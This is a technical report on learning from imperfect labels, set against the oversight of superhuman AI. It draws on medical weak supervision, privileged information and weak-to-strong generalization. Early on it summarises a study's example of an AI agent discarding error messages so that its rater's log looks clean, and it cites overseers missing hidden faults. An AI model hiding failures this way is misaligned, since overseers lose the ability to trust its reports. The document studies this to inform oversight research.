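# When the supervisor sees more than the student, and when it sees less: what learning from imperfect labels teaches about overseeing superhuman AI

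## Who sees what: two ways a supervisor and a student can differ

Supervised learning is machine learning from labeled examples, such as an X-ray marked abnormal or an email marked spam. The labels are rarely perfect. Experts are expensive and make mistakes, cheaper rules make more of them, and for some tasks nobody can label reliably. Research on weak supervision studies how to train on such labels. Scalable oversight, a younger field, studies how people can judge AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The two fields share a good deal of mathematics, but they usually differ in who has the better information. In much medical weak supervision it is the party that supplies the labels, while in the oversight of advanced AI it is the model.

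In the first case, a hospital archive holds chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's written report. A program searches each report for telltale words and labels the X-ray normal or abnormal, and a neural network then trains on only the X-rays and labels. The report may reflect the patient's history and earlier X-rays, but the network never gets that text, in training or in use, because nobody has yet written a report when a new X-ray is taken. Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020) call this cross-modal weak supervision in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*.

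*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the second case, in which an AI agent runs commands to install graphics drivers on a user's computer. The agent has access to the full state of the system, but the person who rates its work sees only a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of that log by discarding them. When the log shows no errors, the person can't tell whether the agent left the system alone or an installation failed and the agent hid the message. Someone who reads clean logs optimistically will rate the hidden failure above a visible one, and training on those ratings will push the agent towards hiding errors.

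### Supervisor, student and view

The supervisor supplies the labels, demonstrations or rewards that the student, a model, trains on. The supervisor can be a radiologist, a set of rules applied to text, the person with the log or another model. Either party "sees" an input if it can use that input when it labels or predicts, and its view is the set of inputs it sees. This report calls a supervisor better-informed if it sees relevant inputs the student lacks, as the hospital's rules do, and less-informed if it lacks relevant inputs the student sees, as the person with the log does.

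Views are nested when one party sees everything the other sees and something more. For example, if a rater sees only the log, and the agent sees the log and the rest of the system, the agent's view contains the rater's. In real cases the views often aren't nested. The hospital is one such case, because the rules don't use the film.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) measured how well labels from chest X-ray reports agree with labels from the images themselves. For 500 studies, one radiologist labeled the summary section of each report without the image, and five others labeled the images without the report or the patient's records. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, averaged between 0.31 and 0.43 over eight categories, depending on how one counts uncertain mentions. In 101 studies the image panel found an enlarged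 heart that the report label lacked. Some of these cases come from intensive care, where patients are X-rayed repeatedly and radiologists often leave an enlarged heart out of the report unless it has changed. In 49 studies the report label recorded edema (fluid in the lungs) where the panel saw none, partly because the reporting radiologist knew the earlier films and wrote phrases like "nearly resolved". The reporting radiologist and the image panel therefore each provided information that the other did not. Part of the disagreement also comes from the instructions, which told the report labeler to mark only the most specific condition, while the image panel judged every condition separately.

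Oversight also has non-nested cases, in which each side knows something the other does not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a non-technical chief executive who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to restructure the login code and, when it inspects that code, finds a latent timing bug that the change would expose. The executive cannot inspect the code, but she knows whether she cares more about reliability or performance, which the agent does not know.

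### What a view allows

The conditional expectation of a quantity, given a view, is the average of that quantity over all cases that look the same in that view. Let Y be 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else, and suppose that 26 of every 100 patients whose films look alike have pneumonia. Then E[Y | film] = 0.26. A doctor who also knows who has a fever can split the same 100 patients into, say, 20 with a fever, of whom 18 have pneumonia, and 80 without, of whom 8 do. Given both film and fever, the conditional expectation is 0.9 for patients with a fever and 0.1 for those without.

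Irreducible error is the error that the best possible predictor still makes when using a given view. From the film alone, the best yes-or-no answer for those 100 patients is "no pneumonia", which is wrong 26 times. More films or a bigger network would not help, because the film does not contain what separates the sick from the healthy. With the fever recorded, the best answers are wrong only 10 times (2 in the first group, 8 in the second), so irreducible error depends on the view. For numerical predictions scored by squared error, it is the average of (Y − E[Y | V])², where V is the view.

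Labels can also be wrong, in two ways that affect training differently. Random errors vary among cases the student can't tell apart, or arise by chance, so they can average out. For example, a clerk might flip one label in fifty by mistake, whatever the film looks like. Systematic errors recur whenever the student sees the same input, so the student can learn them. Suppose the rules mark every intensive-care film as free of heart enlargement because the reports on those films never mention it. Such films show tubes and monitor leads, so a network can learn to label the heart normal when it detects tubes. Omissions of this kind are common in report labels. *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) compared report labels with image labels for 500 cases and found that false positives were very rare, and that when the report labels missed a finding, it was usually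 because the report never mentioned it.

Whether an error counts as systematic depends on what the student sees, not on how regular the error looks to the supervisor. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to recheck the labels of a large public chest CT dataset against its reports. Agreement was 96.4% over all 18 categories but only 79.4% for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), and some of the mismatches involved the abbreviation "LAP". A rule that misreads an abbreviation fails every time the abbreviation appears, so the error looks systematic to a supervisor that reads the reports. But a scan does not show which abbreviation a radiologist prefers, so for a student that sees only scans the error is closer to random, unless, say, one hospital favors the abbreviation and its scanner leaves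 a recognizable trace in the images.

### More information or more ability

So far the parties have differed in their inputs, but they can also differ in what they make of the same inputs. The terms for these two differences come from work on machines that teach machines. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) brought two older methods into one framework. In distillation, a large model labels data for a small one. Both receive the same input, and the teacher's advantage is its greater capacity. In the second method, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed, the teacher has privileged information, meaning inputs available to it during training but never to the student in use. In the paper's example, the student gets the image of a biopsy and the teacher gets an oncologist's report on that image. The teacher can even be the simpler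 model, because its inputs already contain most of the information it needs in a usable form.

Extra information means having more inputs, while extra ability means making better use of the same inputs. In a chess puzzle, for example, a strong player and a weak player both see the whole board, and the position determines the best move, so the irreducible error is zero for both. The weak player still gets the move wrong because they can't work out the conditional expectation, even though the board determines it.

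Both methods in the framework give the teacher the advantage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reverses the ability gap. On tasks that included chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the larger student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. The experiment is an analogy for people supervising superhuman systems, such as an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could in principle scroll through every line. Burns and colleagues also note that a weak model's mistakes depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than label noise spread evenly over the data.

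Overseeing superhuman AI can involve either gap, and often will involve both. The agent that hides an error message has more information than its supervisor, and the assistant with its million lines has more ability. In practice, a supervisor who lacks ability also ends up lacking information. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They tested the code and looked through its results, but left out the check that could have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread the results. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks while their success at finding defects varied a lot, so they had little sense of what they were missing.

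Experimenters can easily create an information gap by withholding a text from the judge, but a gap in ability is harder to create. To study gaps in ability, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended earlier work on withheld texts to mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that the gap should ideally come from several capabilities, because it is doubtful that hidden information alone fairly represents superhuman ability.

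### Cross-modal data programming

Before 2020, several groups had trained image models on labels from radiology reports, each with rules written for its own project. Dunnmon and colleagues replaced these with a single method and compared it with large sets of hand labels on the same data. They built on data programming, which combines many unreliable labeling rules into one set of labels.

A clinician first writes short programs called labeling functions. Each takes a report and returns "normal" or "abnormal", or abstains. One returns "abnormal" if the report contains a word that begins with "pneumo". Others look up medical terms or use the report's length, since short reports tend to describe healthy patients. The four tasks needed an average of 14 functions per task, each about six lines of code. The clinicians tuned them on a few hundred labeled examples.

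The functions overlap and contradict one another, so the next step weighs them. Running m functions over n reports gives a table of votes, Λ, with n rows and m columns. A statistical model treats the true labels Y as unknown and looks for the accuracies θ that make the observed votes most probable:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of −log Σ_Y p_θ(Y, Λ)

The sum covers every possible assignment of true labels, so we can fit the model without knowing which assignment is correct. Roughly, a function gets more weight if it often agrees with other reliable functions. The method must assume that most of the functions are right more often than a coin toss, because otherwise the votes would fit the truth and its opposite equally well. The model then gives each report a probability, such as a 90% chance of "abnormal".

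Some reports get no votes. To cover these, the researchers could add an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence. It learns to predict the combined label from a report's raw words, and can then label every report. They used it only when the combined labels covered less than 90% of the development set or scored below 90 on accuracy there, which happened with the chest and knee films.

Last comes the student. The image network, with parameters w, trains on the films xᵢ and the probabilistic labels ỹᵢ:

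ŵ = argmin over w of Σᵢ E[ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), ỹᵢ)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the expectation averages over the label's uncertainty. A film with a 90% label counts as nine-tenths of an abnormal example and one-tenth of a normal one. The network uses no text in this step or when it classifies new films.

| Task | Student's input | Training set | Labeling functions | Compared with hand labels |
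|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest triage, normal or abnormal | One X-ray | 50,000 films | 20 | No significant difference from the full set |
| Knee triage, normal or abnormal | Series of X-rays | 30,000 films | 18 | Several points better than the full set |
| Bleeding inside the skull | Head CT scan | 4,000 scans | 7 | No significant difference from the full set |
| Onset of a seizure | 12 seconds of brain-wave (EEG) signal | 30,000 clips | 11 | No significant difference from a tenth of the set |

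Accuracy was measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 50 points and a perfect model scores 100. Averaged over the four tasks, the students came within 1.75 points of models trained on the full hand-labeled sets, which took physician-years to label. They beat models trained on a tenth of those labels, or physician-months of work, by 10.25 points. Writing the functions took under 8 hours of clinician time per task, whereas labeling the 50,000 chest X-rays by hand would take about 1,360 hours at the typical reading time of 1 minute 38 seconds per film. Accuracy also rose as the researchers added unlabeled films while keeping the functions fixed, probably because label mistakes unrelated to anything visible in the image tend to average out over thousands of examples.

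The 10.25-point lead compares cheap labels on a full dataset with hand labels on a tenth of it, so it reflects the quantity of labels at least as much as their quality. The 1.75-point gap averages a win on the knee task with a clear shortfall on the seizure task. For the head scans, a single annotator produced the hand labels by reading each report. Both students therefore learned from labels based on the same text, which makes their near-tie on that task much less surprising. Two radiology fellows agreed on the test labels for that task, but only 39 of the 340 scans showed bleeding. All the data came from one hospital.

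Language models have since replaced handwritten rules. In *More performant and scalable*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) labeled about 50,000 chest CT scans from their reports for $3. Image models trained on those labels did as well as models trained on the dataset's official labels. In *Report Supervision*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the tumor counts, sizes and locations in as many as 41,418 reports to teach a model to outline tumors.

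### A small example with two views

The two directions are easiest to compare on a toy problem with three variables, each 0 or 1. X is a coarse feature that takes either value with equal chance. Z is a fine detail that equals 1 in 20% of cases, independently of X. The true label Y is 1 only when exactly one of X and Z is 1.

| X | Z | Y | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
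| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

We can think of Z as marking the cases where appearances are misleading. In the hospital, X might be a shadow on the film, and Z a fact in the patient's history that overturns what the shadow suggests. On the computer, X might be a log that appears to show success, and Z a fact outside the log that means the task failed.

One party sees both X and Z, and the other sees only X. The example matches the X-ray case when the supervisor sees both, and the log case when the student does. The views are nested, unlike those of a real report and a real film. Both parties infer everything they can from what they see, so they differ only in information, not ability. The party that sees only X may know that Z equals 1 in a fifth of all cases, but it never learns which ones.

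## What the student learns on average in each direction

A student has to give the same answer to all cases it can't tell apart. Suppose its loss is the squared difference between its answer and each label, and that of 100 films it can't tell apart, 26 are labeled 1 and 74 are labeled 0. Its average loss is 0.26 if it answers 0 and 0.25 if it answers 0.5. The average loss is lowest, at about 0.19, when it answers 0.26, the mean of the labels.

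The same holds in general. Let L be the supervisor's label, V the student's view and g(V) the student's prediction. The average squared error on the labels splits into two parts:

E[(L − g(V))²] = E[(L − E[L | V])²] + E[(E[L | V] − g(V))²]

The cross term from expanding the square is zero because the labels' deviations from their mean add up to zero within each group of lookalike cases. The student's prediction appears only in the last part, which is zero when g(V) = E[L | V]. So with enough data, enough capacity and training that finds the best fit, the student learns the average label given its view. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, gives the same result.

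This argument does not involve the truth, Y, so what the student learns about Y depends on how the average label relates to it. That relationship differs between the two directions.

### A supervisor who sees more

If the labels are correct, L = Y and the student learns E[Y | V], the best prediction its view allows. The supervisor may have used a hundred facts that the student never sees, but their effects average out over cases that look the same to the student.

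The supervisor doesn't even need to know the truth. Suppose it supplies its best probability from a wider view W, which includes everything in V. An average of finer averages is just the coarser average, so

E[ E[Y | W] | V ] = E[Y | V]

Probability theorists call this the tower property. In the fever example, a student that sees only the film learns the average of the doctor's probabilities, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, which is the same value it would have learned from the true diagnoses.

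The condition that W includes V matters for X-ray reports, because a program that reads only the report does not see the film. Its best probability is E[Y | report], and the average of that over films that look alike need not equal E[Y | film]. If radiologists tend to leave out a finding that is plain on the film, the student learns a rate that is too low for those films. The two averages are equal if the film adds nothing about the diagnosis beyond what the report says. That is reasonable to expect of a careful report on a new finding, but not of a report on an intensive care patient whose enlarged heart hasn't changed.

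### A supervisor who sees less

Now let the supervisor see only S, and let the student's view V include S and more. The supervisor's label is some function h(S). Any two cases that look the same to the student also look the same to the supervisor, who gives them the same label. There is nothing to average, and

E[ h(S) | V ] = h(S)

The student learns the supervisor's judgment. It doesn't use its additional inputs, because they don't help predict the label once S is known. This holds even if the supervisor makes the best possible use of S, so that h(S) is E[Y | S], and more data of the same kind doesn't change it. If the supervisor also makes random slips, those average out, but the student still learns the underlying judgment. In the graphics-driver case, a model that learns to predict the rater's scores can see the error messages that the agent discarded, but the scores depend only on the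 log, so the messages don't improve its predictions.

### The example solved

In the running example, Y equals X unless Z is 1, which happens in 20% of cases. The first student sees only X and gets correct labels. When X = 0, 20% of the labels are 1, so the student learns to predict a probability of 0.2 that Y is 1. When X = 1, it learns to predict 0.8. If it must answer yes or no, it answers yes when X = 1 and no when X = 0. It is then wrong in the 20% of cases where Z is 1, which is the lowest error rate any function of X can achieve.

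In the reverse case, the supervisor sees only X. Since Y equals X four times out of five, the supervisor's best yes-or-no label is X. The student sees both X and Z, but the label equals X whatever Z is, so the student learns to predict X.

| X | Z | Y | Student sees X, labels are Y | Student sees X and Z, labels are X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
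| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The two students make the same decisions and so the same mistakes, all of which occur where Z is 1. These mistakes are unavoidable for the student that sees only X. The student that sees both could avoid them all, because X and Z together determine Y, but its labels didn't train it to use Z.

### One identity for both directions

A single formula covers both students. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) treat functions as vectors and define the squared distance between two functions, ‖a − b‖², as their average squared difference. Let f be the true function and g = f + e the supervisor's labels, where e is the supervisor's error. The student can represent some class of functions, and adding or rescaling members of the class always gives another member. Training picks the member closest to g.

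Geometrically this is an orthogonal projection, like dropping a point straight down onto a floor. It splits any function into a part P that the class can express and a perpendicular remainder Q. The student therefore learns Pg = Pf + Pe. Subtracting the truth leaves Pe − Qf, and since these two pieces are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

student's error = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

supervisor's error = ‖Qe‖² + ‖Pe‖²

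The student's error is the sum of ‖Qf‖², which would remain even with perfect labels, and ‖Pe‖², the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express, which it reproduces in full. The student does not reproduce the rest of the supervisor's error, ‖Qe‖², so it has lower error than its supervisor exactly when ‖Qe‖² is larger than ‖Qf‖².

In Li and Cai's work, the class contains the functions the student's architecture can represent, such as linear functions of some fixed features. Applying the identity to views is this report's own step. The functions of a view V also form such a class, and the orthogonal projection onto it is the conditional expectation given V. The floor is then the irreducible error of the student's view, and the inherited part is what remains of the supervisor's error after averaging over everything the student can't see.

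| Direction | Floor of the student's view | Inherited from the supervisor | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor sees X and Z, student sees X | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Supervisor sees X, student sees X and Z | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With correct labels, the student that sees only X is off by 0.2 in 80% of cases and by 0.8 in the other 20%, so its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The student that sees both variables is off by 1 in 20% of cases, so its average squared error is 0.20. The difference comes only from the supervisor's confidence. If the supervisor had labeled with 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1, the second student's error would also have been 0.16.

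The identity also shows why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a teacher. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the floor is 2 and the supervisors' average squared error is 5, the sum of a component of size 4 and one of size 1. If the student's class can express only the small component, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is below the supervisors'. If it can express only the large one, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6, even though the supervisors are just as accurate.

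### When disagreement with the supervisor measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a related result two years earlier. Let d be the average squared difference between two functions. Under two conditions,

d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

The last term is the misfit, the distance between the supervisor's labels and the student's best fit to them. The student improves on the supervisor by at least that much.

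When the truth lies in the student's class, Qf is zero and the floor disappears. By the identity, the student's gain (the supervisor's error minus the student's) is then ‖Qe‖². The misfit (the squared distance between the labels and the student's fit) is also ‖Qe‖², so gain and misfit are equal.

Charikar and colleagues' theorem covers more kinds of student, because it requires only a convex class, meaning one that contains every weighted average of two of its members. The proof uses a small step from the student's fit towards the truth. If the truth is in the class, the step stays in the class, because the class is convex. The fit was already the member of the class closest to the labels, so the step can't end closer to them. The angle at the fit between the truth and the labels is therefore at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite it is at least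 the sum of the squares of the other two sides. That side runs from the supervisor's labels to the truth, which gives the inequality.

In the running example, a student that sees only X cannot represent Y, so the truth lies outside its class. The supervisor's labels are correct, so their error is 0, and the student's misfit is 0.16. The inequality would then require a student error of at most −0.16, but error cannot be negative. When the supervisor sees more, the misfit measures how much the student loses. Charikar and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation when the better network labeled data for the worse one, and their plots of gain against misfit became mirror images of the originals. When the supervisor sees less, both conditions hold in the example, but the student fits the labels perfectly, so the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero.

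They also proved the inequality for a truth slightly outside the class, at squared distance ε, up to an error of order √ε plus terms that shrink as the number of training examples grows. In their simulations the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. They then tried real data on molecules, with a large pretrained network as the student and smaller ones as supervisors. One task was to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. They trained a student on each of eight supervisors' labels and estimated its error by subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error. The student with the lowest estimate, 0.90, was the best of the eight, but its true error was 1.07. All eight students had true errors above their estimates, by between 0.04 and 0.17, so the error terms are not negligible in practice. The method also requires correct labels to measure the supervisor's true error.

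The theorem doesn't cover classification or non-convex classes, although Charikar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some of their experiments with non-convex classes. A bigger network also isn't always the stronger one. When they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, the two-layer network learned better features than the eight-layer one, and the misfit again measured a loss.

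### How students still beat a supervisor who sees less

Large language models did beat their weaker supervisors in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, so at least one assumption behind the argument for pure copying must fail in practice. Those assumptions are unlimited data, unlimited capacity, training that reaches the best fit, and a student with no prior knowledge. Theorists have relaxed each one.

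*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) limits the student's data. The supervisor and student are identical linear models with p inputs, and the student trains on m examples that the supervisor labels. If m is at least p, the labels determine every coefficient, and the student becomes an exact copy. If m is smaller, many sets of coefficients fit the labels, and the usual method chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. The student then keeps only the part of the supervisor's coefficients that lies in directions the m examples span, and it keeps more in directions where the inputs vary more. It loses some of the supervisor's knowledge and some of its error, and it outperforms the supervisor if it loses more error than knowledge.

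Whether the student gains depends on how the inputs vary. If they vary equally in all directions, knowledge and error shrink at the same rate and the student gains nothing. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume instead that the variance in the i-th direction falls as i^(−α), that the supervisor trained on noisy labels, and that it had fewer examples than inputs. For α between 1 and 2, in the limit of large p, the student beats the supervisor when m is any fixed fraction of p. For α between 2 and about 2.41, that fraction must exceed a critical value. In another of their models, the student has more features than the supervisor, but it still becomes an exact copy of the supervisor once both m and the student's number of features exceed p.

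When the labels are correct, more examples bring the student closer to the best it can do with what it can see, but when they come from a weaker supervisor, more examples can eventually bring it closer to the supervisor's mistakes. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments with language models in which the student's advantage over the supervisor shrank towards zero as the number of supervisor-labeled examples grew, even though a large gap in capacity remained.

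Regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, can have a similar effect to scarce data. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training loss. In the paper's setting, the best λ for the supervisor is the variance of the label noise times the number of inputs per training example. With 500 inputs, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best λ is 0.25. A supervisor with a smaller λ has fitted some of the noise, and a student with a suitable λ of its own can remove part of that noise. If the supervisor's λ is at or above the best value, a student that uses the same kind of penalty never beats the supervisor.

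A penalized student is no longer a projection, so the identity needs a third term for the interaction between the supervisor's error and the student's own bias. Li and Cai give a one-number example in which the truth is 1 and the student halves every label. The student learns 0.5 from the correct label 1, a squared error of 0.25, but learns the true value from the wrong label 2. Li and Cai prove that the third term is zero for every possible truth and error only if the student is an orthogonal projection.

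Stopping training early also filters error, because a student typically fits the strongest patterns in its labels first and the finer detail later. Much of this work uses random-feature networks, which have a fixed random first layer and a second layer that learns. A network's strength is its width, the number of features it has. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the student's error can scale as the square of its teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to a hundredth. The result assumes that the target has a single degree of complexity and that the features behave like Gaussian ones. Other targets and stopping times can give a smaller gain or none.

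*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates two sources of improvement, bias and variance, where variance is the part of the teacher's error that comes from its particular sample and features. If variance dominates, the student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's. The student can learn at the best possible rate even when the teacher's variance does not fall at all.

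In these models the supervisor errs because it has too little data, too much noise or too few features. A missing input is a different problem. In the running example, suppose a penalty makes the student shrink its predictions towards 0.5. At the best amount of shrinkage it predicts 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1, and its squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.16. But it still answers X every time, so it is wrong in the same 20% of cases. Shrinkage makes the student less overconfident, but it can't help the student learn about Z, because the labels are 1 exactly half the time whether Z is 0 or 1.

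To use inputs that the supervisor lacks, the student needs another source of knowledge about them. Moniri and Hassani consider two ways in which pretraining could supply it. In the first, the student's penalty is lighter on directions found useful in pretraining. The student can then beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty, if those directions match the task well enough. In the second, the truth has an easy component and a hard one. They compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary and grammar (easy to learn, but specific to the task) and logical reasoning (hard to learn, but useful everywhere). The supervisor learns only the easy component. The student already has the hard one from pretraining, and one step of training on the supervisor's labels adds the easy one without erasing the hard one. Their proof covers that single step and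 shows that the student's weights align with both components. They warn that too much training on the supervisor's data could make the student forget the hard one.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) offers an account that doesn't need such a head start. Each input has an easy part and a hard part. The supervisor sees only the easy part and the student sees both, so the views are nested. Some examples contain only an easy pattern, some only a hard pattern, and some both. On the examples with both, the supervisor uses the easy pattern to label correctly, and the student can learn that the hard pattern goes with the same label. The student can then classify examples that contain only the hard pattern, where the supervisor sees no useful pattern.

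Suppose the supervisor recognizes spam by its wording, and the student sees both the wording and the sender's address. Many messages with telltale wording come from the same few addresses, so the student learns to associate those addresses with spam and can catch a politely worded message from one of them. But the supervisor labels such polite messages as legitimate. If the training data contains many of them, a flexible student will learn to label them legitimate too, copying the supervisor's mistake. The mechanism therefore needs students that generalize from the messages where wording and address both indicate spam, instead of fitting every label. It also needs redundancy between the two sets of inputs, so that the student's extra inputs correlate with the supervisor's correct labels strongly enough for the student to learn the connection. In the running example, Z is independent of X,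 so there is no redundancy.

The experiments fit this account. Sprocket Lab's post about the work, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens* (2025), reports that adding examples with both patterns barely changed the supervisor but greatly improved the student. The researchers looked for such examples among those that the supervisor labeled confidently and that resembled the hard ones. Choosing data sources with many such examples improved the student further. The researchers describe their model as a simple version of what is probably a more complex mechanism. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyzes a related case in which an image network learns from a simpler, linear one and the signals vary in difficulty.

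### Learning faster from a supervisor who sees more

A better-informed supervisor can't reduce the lowest error the student can reach from what it sees, but it may help the student reach that error with fewer examples. In the fever example, correct yes-or-no labels for the 100 lookalike patients have a mean of 0.26 and a variance of 0.19. The doctor's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean but a variance of only 0.10, so the student needs about half as many patients to estimate the mean equally well.

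In theory, privileged information can reduce the number of examples a student needs by much more. With n training examples, the upper bound on the gap between the student's error on new cases and its training error typically shrinks as 1/√n when no function in the student's class separates the training examples perfectly, and can shrink as 1/n when one does. Lopez-Paz and colleagues point out that 1,000 examples at the fast rate may therefore give as tight a bound as a million at the slow rate. Vapnik proposed that a teacher could use privileged information to explain which examples are hard, and so move the student from the slow rate towards the fast one.

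Lopez-Paz and colleagues put this into practice with a method called generalized distillation:

1. Train a teacher on the privileged inputs and the true labels.
2. Let the teacher assign a probability to each training example. A "temperature" setting controls how soft these probabilities are.
3. Train the student on its ordinary inputs, with a penalty of (1 − λ) times its loss on the true labels plus λ times its loss on the teacher's probabilities. Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the student imitates the teacher.

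Their argument for faster learning assumes that the teacher learns at the fast rate and that the student learns from the teacher at a rate faster than 1/√n. They believe the second assumption usually holds, because a probability carries more information than a yes or no, but they don't prove it. The argument also requires the teacher to be simple and its function class to come closer to the truth than the student's.

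In four simulations they gave a linear student 200 training examples with 50 inputs each, and varied what the teacher saw.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher's accuracy | Student without teacher | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the boundary between the classes | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The student's inputs before noise corrupts them | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three inputs that matter, the same three for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
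| The three inputs that matter, a different three for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The teacher helps when it knows something about the rule that links the student's inputs to the labels, such as that 47 of the 50 inputs are irrelevant, but not when its advantage lies in facts about each case that the student will never see. When noise as strong as the signal corrupts the inputs, no rule based on them is right more than 75% of the time, so the student can't match the teacher's 90%. When the relevant inputs change from one example to the next, the student can't tell from what it sees which three matter.

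Tests on real images showed the same limits. Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a teacher on handwritten digits at full resolution and a student on versions shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The teacher clearly helped with 300 or 500 examples, but the benefit faded with more examples, as one would expect if a teacher speeds up learning without lowering the minimum error the student can reach. In another test, closer to the hospital's pipeline, a teacher learned from 300 labeled photographs and then assigned label probabilities to all 50,000 in the set. The student, which saw noisy versions of the photographs, improved significantly when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the full set. Distilling only the 300 labeled photographs brought no improvement.

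The theory also has weaknesses. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) examines a method that searches for two functions at once: a classifier for the student's inputs, and a function of the privileged inputs that marks training examples to ignore. The number of examples the method needs depends on the capacity of the combined search, where the capacity of a class of functions is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Earlier work had claimed that the capacities of the two classes add up, but Sharoni and Sabato found a counterexample in which two classes of capacity d combine to 3d. They also showed that worst-case guarantees for this method can't improve on ordinary training unless the capacity of the privileged class is similar to or smaller than the student's. That condition usually fails when high-resolution scans are used to help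 train a low-resolution classifier. The digit experiment worked anyway, but it used a different method, and a worst-case bound doesn't rule out success on a particular dataset.

*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) separates the potential of privileged information from its realization, which earlier work had conflated. The potential is the difference in error between a model that always has the information and a model that never does. The realization is how much of that difference remains when a model has to work without the information. A standard way to deploy such a model is to average its predictions over the likely values of the missing input, given the visible ones, which is the same step as in the tower property. In the running example, Z has a potential of 0.16, because a model with both variables makes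 no errors. Averaging over Z gives predictions of 0.2 and 0.8, which brings the error back to 0.16. A student trained without Z would learn the same predictions from enough correct labels.

*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026), by Ding and Akoglu, applies privileged information to foundation models that pretrain on many synthetic tables and then predict missing labels in a new table in one pass. A program generates each synthetic table, so the researchers can give the model a description of that program during pretraining. The model also learns to reconstruct the description from the table, so it doesn't need to be given the description later. It learned faster and ended with a lower loss than a model trained without the description. The lowest achievable loss could still be the same, because the reconstruction uses only what the table contains, and ordinary pretraining may have stopped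 short of the best possible prediction. Ding and Akoglu had to design their privileged inputs largely by experiment, because the theory describes when such inputs speed up learning but not how to construct them.

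## Which label errors average out and which are copied

When labels are cheap and unreliable, the usual remedy is to collect more of them. Dunnmon and colleagues give the intuition that a large volume of noisy data can sometimes train a better model than a small amount of hand-labeled data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 films that look alike come from patients with pneumonia, and a labeler gets one film in five wrong regardless of how it looks. About 740 films receive the label "pneumonia", 720 correctly and 20 by mistake. The majority label is right, and more films would make that majority more secure. Systematic errors don't cancel this way, however many films there are.

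### When the error rate depends only on the truth

Let r0 be the share of truly negative cases that the labeler marks positive, and r1 the share of truly positive cases that the labeler marks negative. If both rates are the same for every input x, then

P(label = 1 | x) = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1) P(Y = 1 | x)

A negative case gets the label 1 with probability r0 and a positive case with probability 1 − r1, and the formula averages these two probabilities. Such errors are called class-conditional noise because the chance of an error depends only on the case's true class.

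With r0 = r1 = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.6 P(Y = 1 | x). A film with a 90% chance of pneumonia gets an average label of 0.74, a film with a 10% chance gets 0.26, and a film with a 50% chance stays at 0.5. No film crosses 0.5, so a student that answers yes above 0.5 makes the same decisions as one trained on correct labels.

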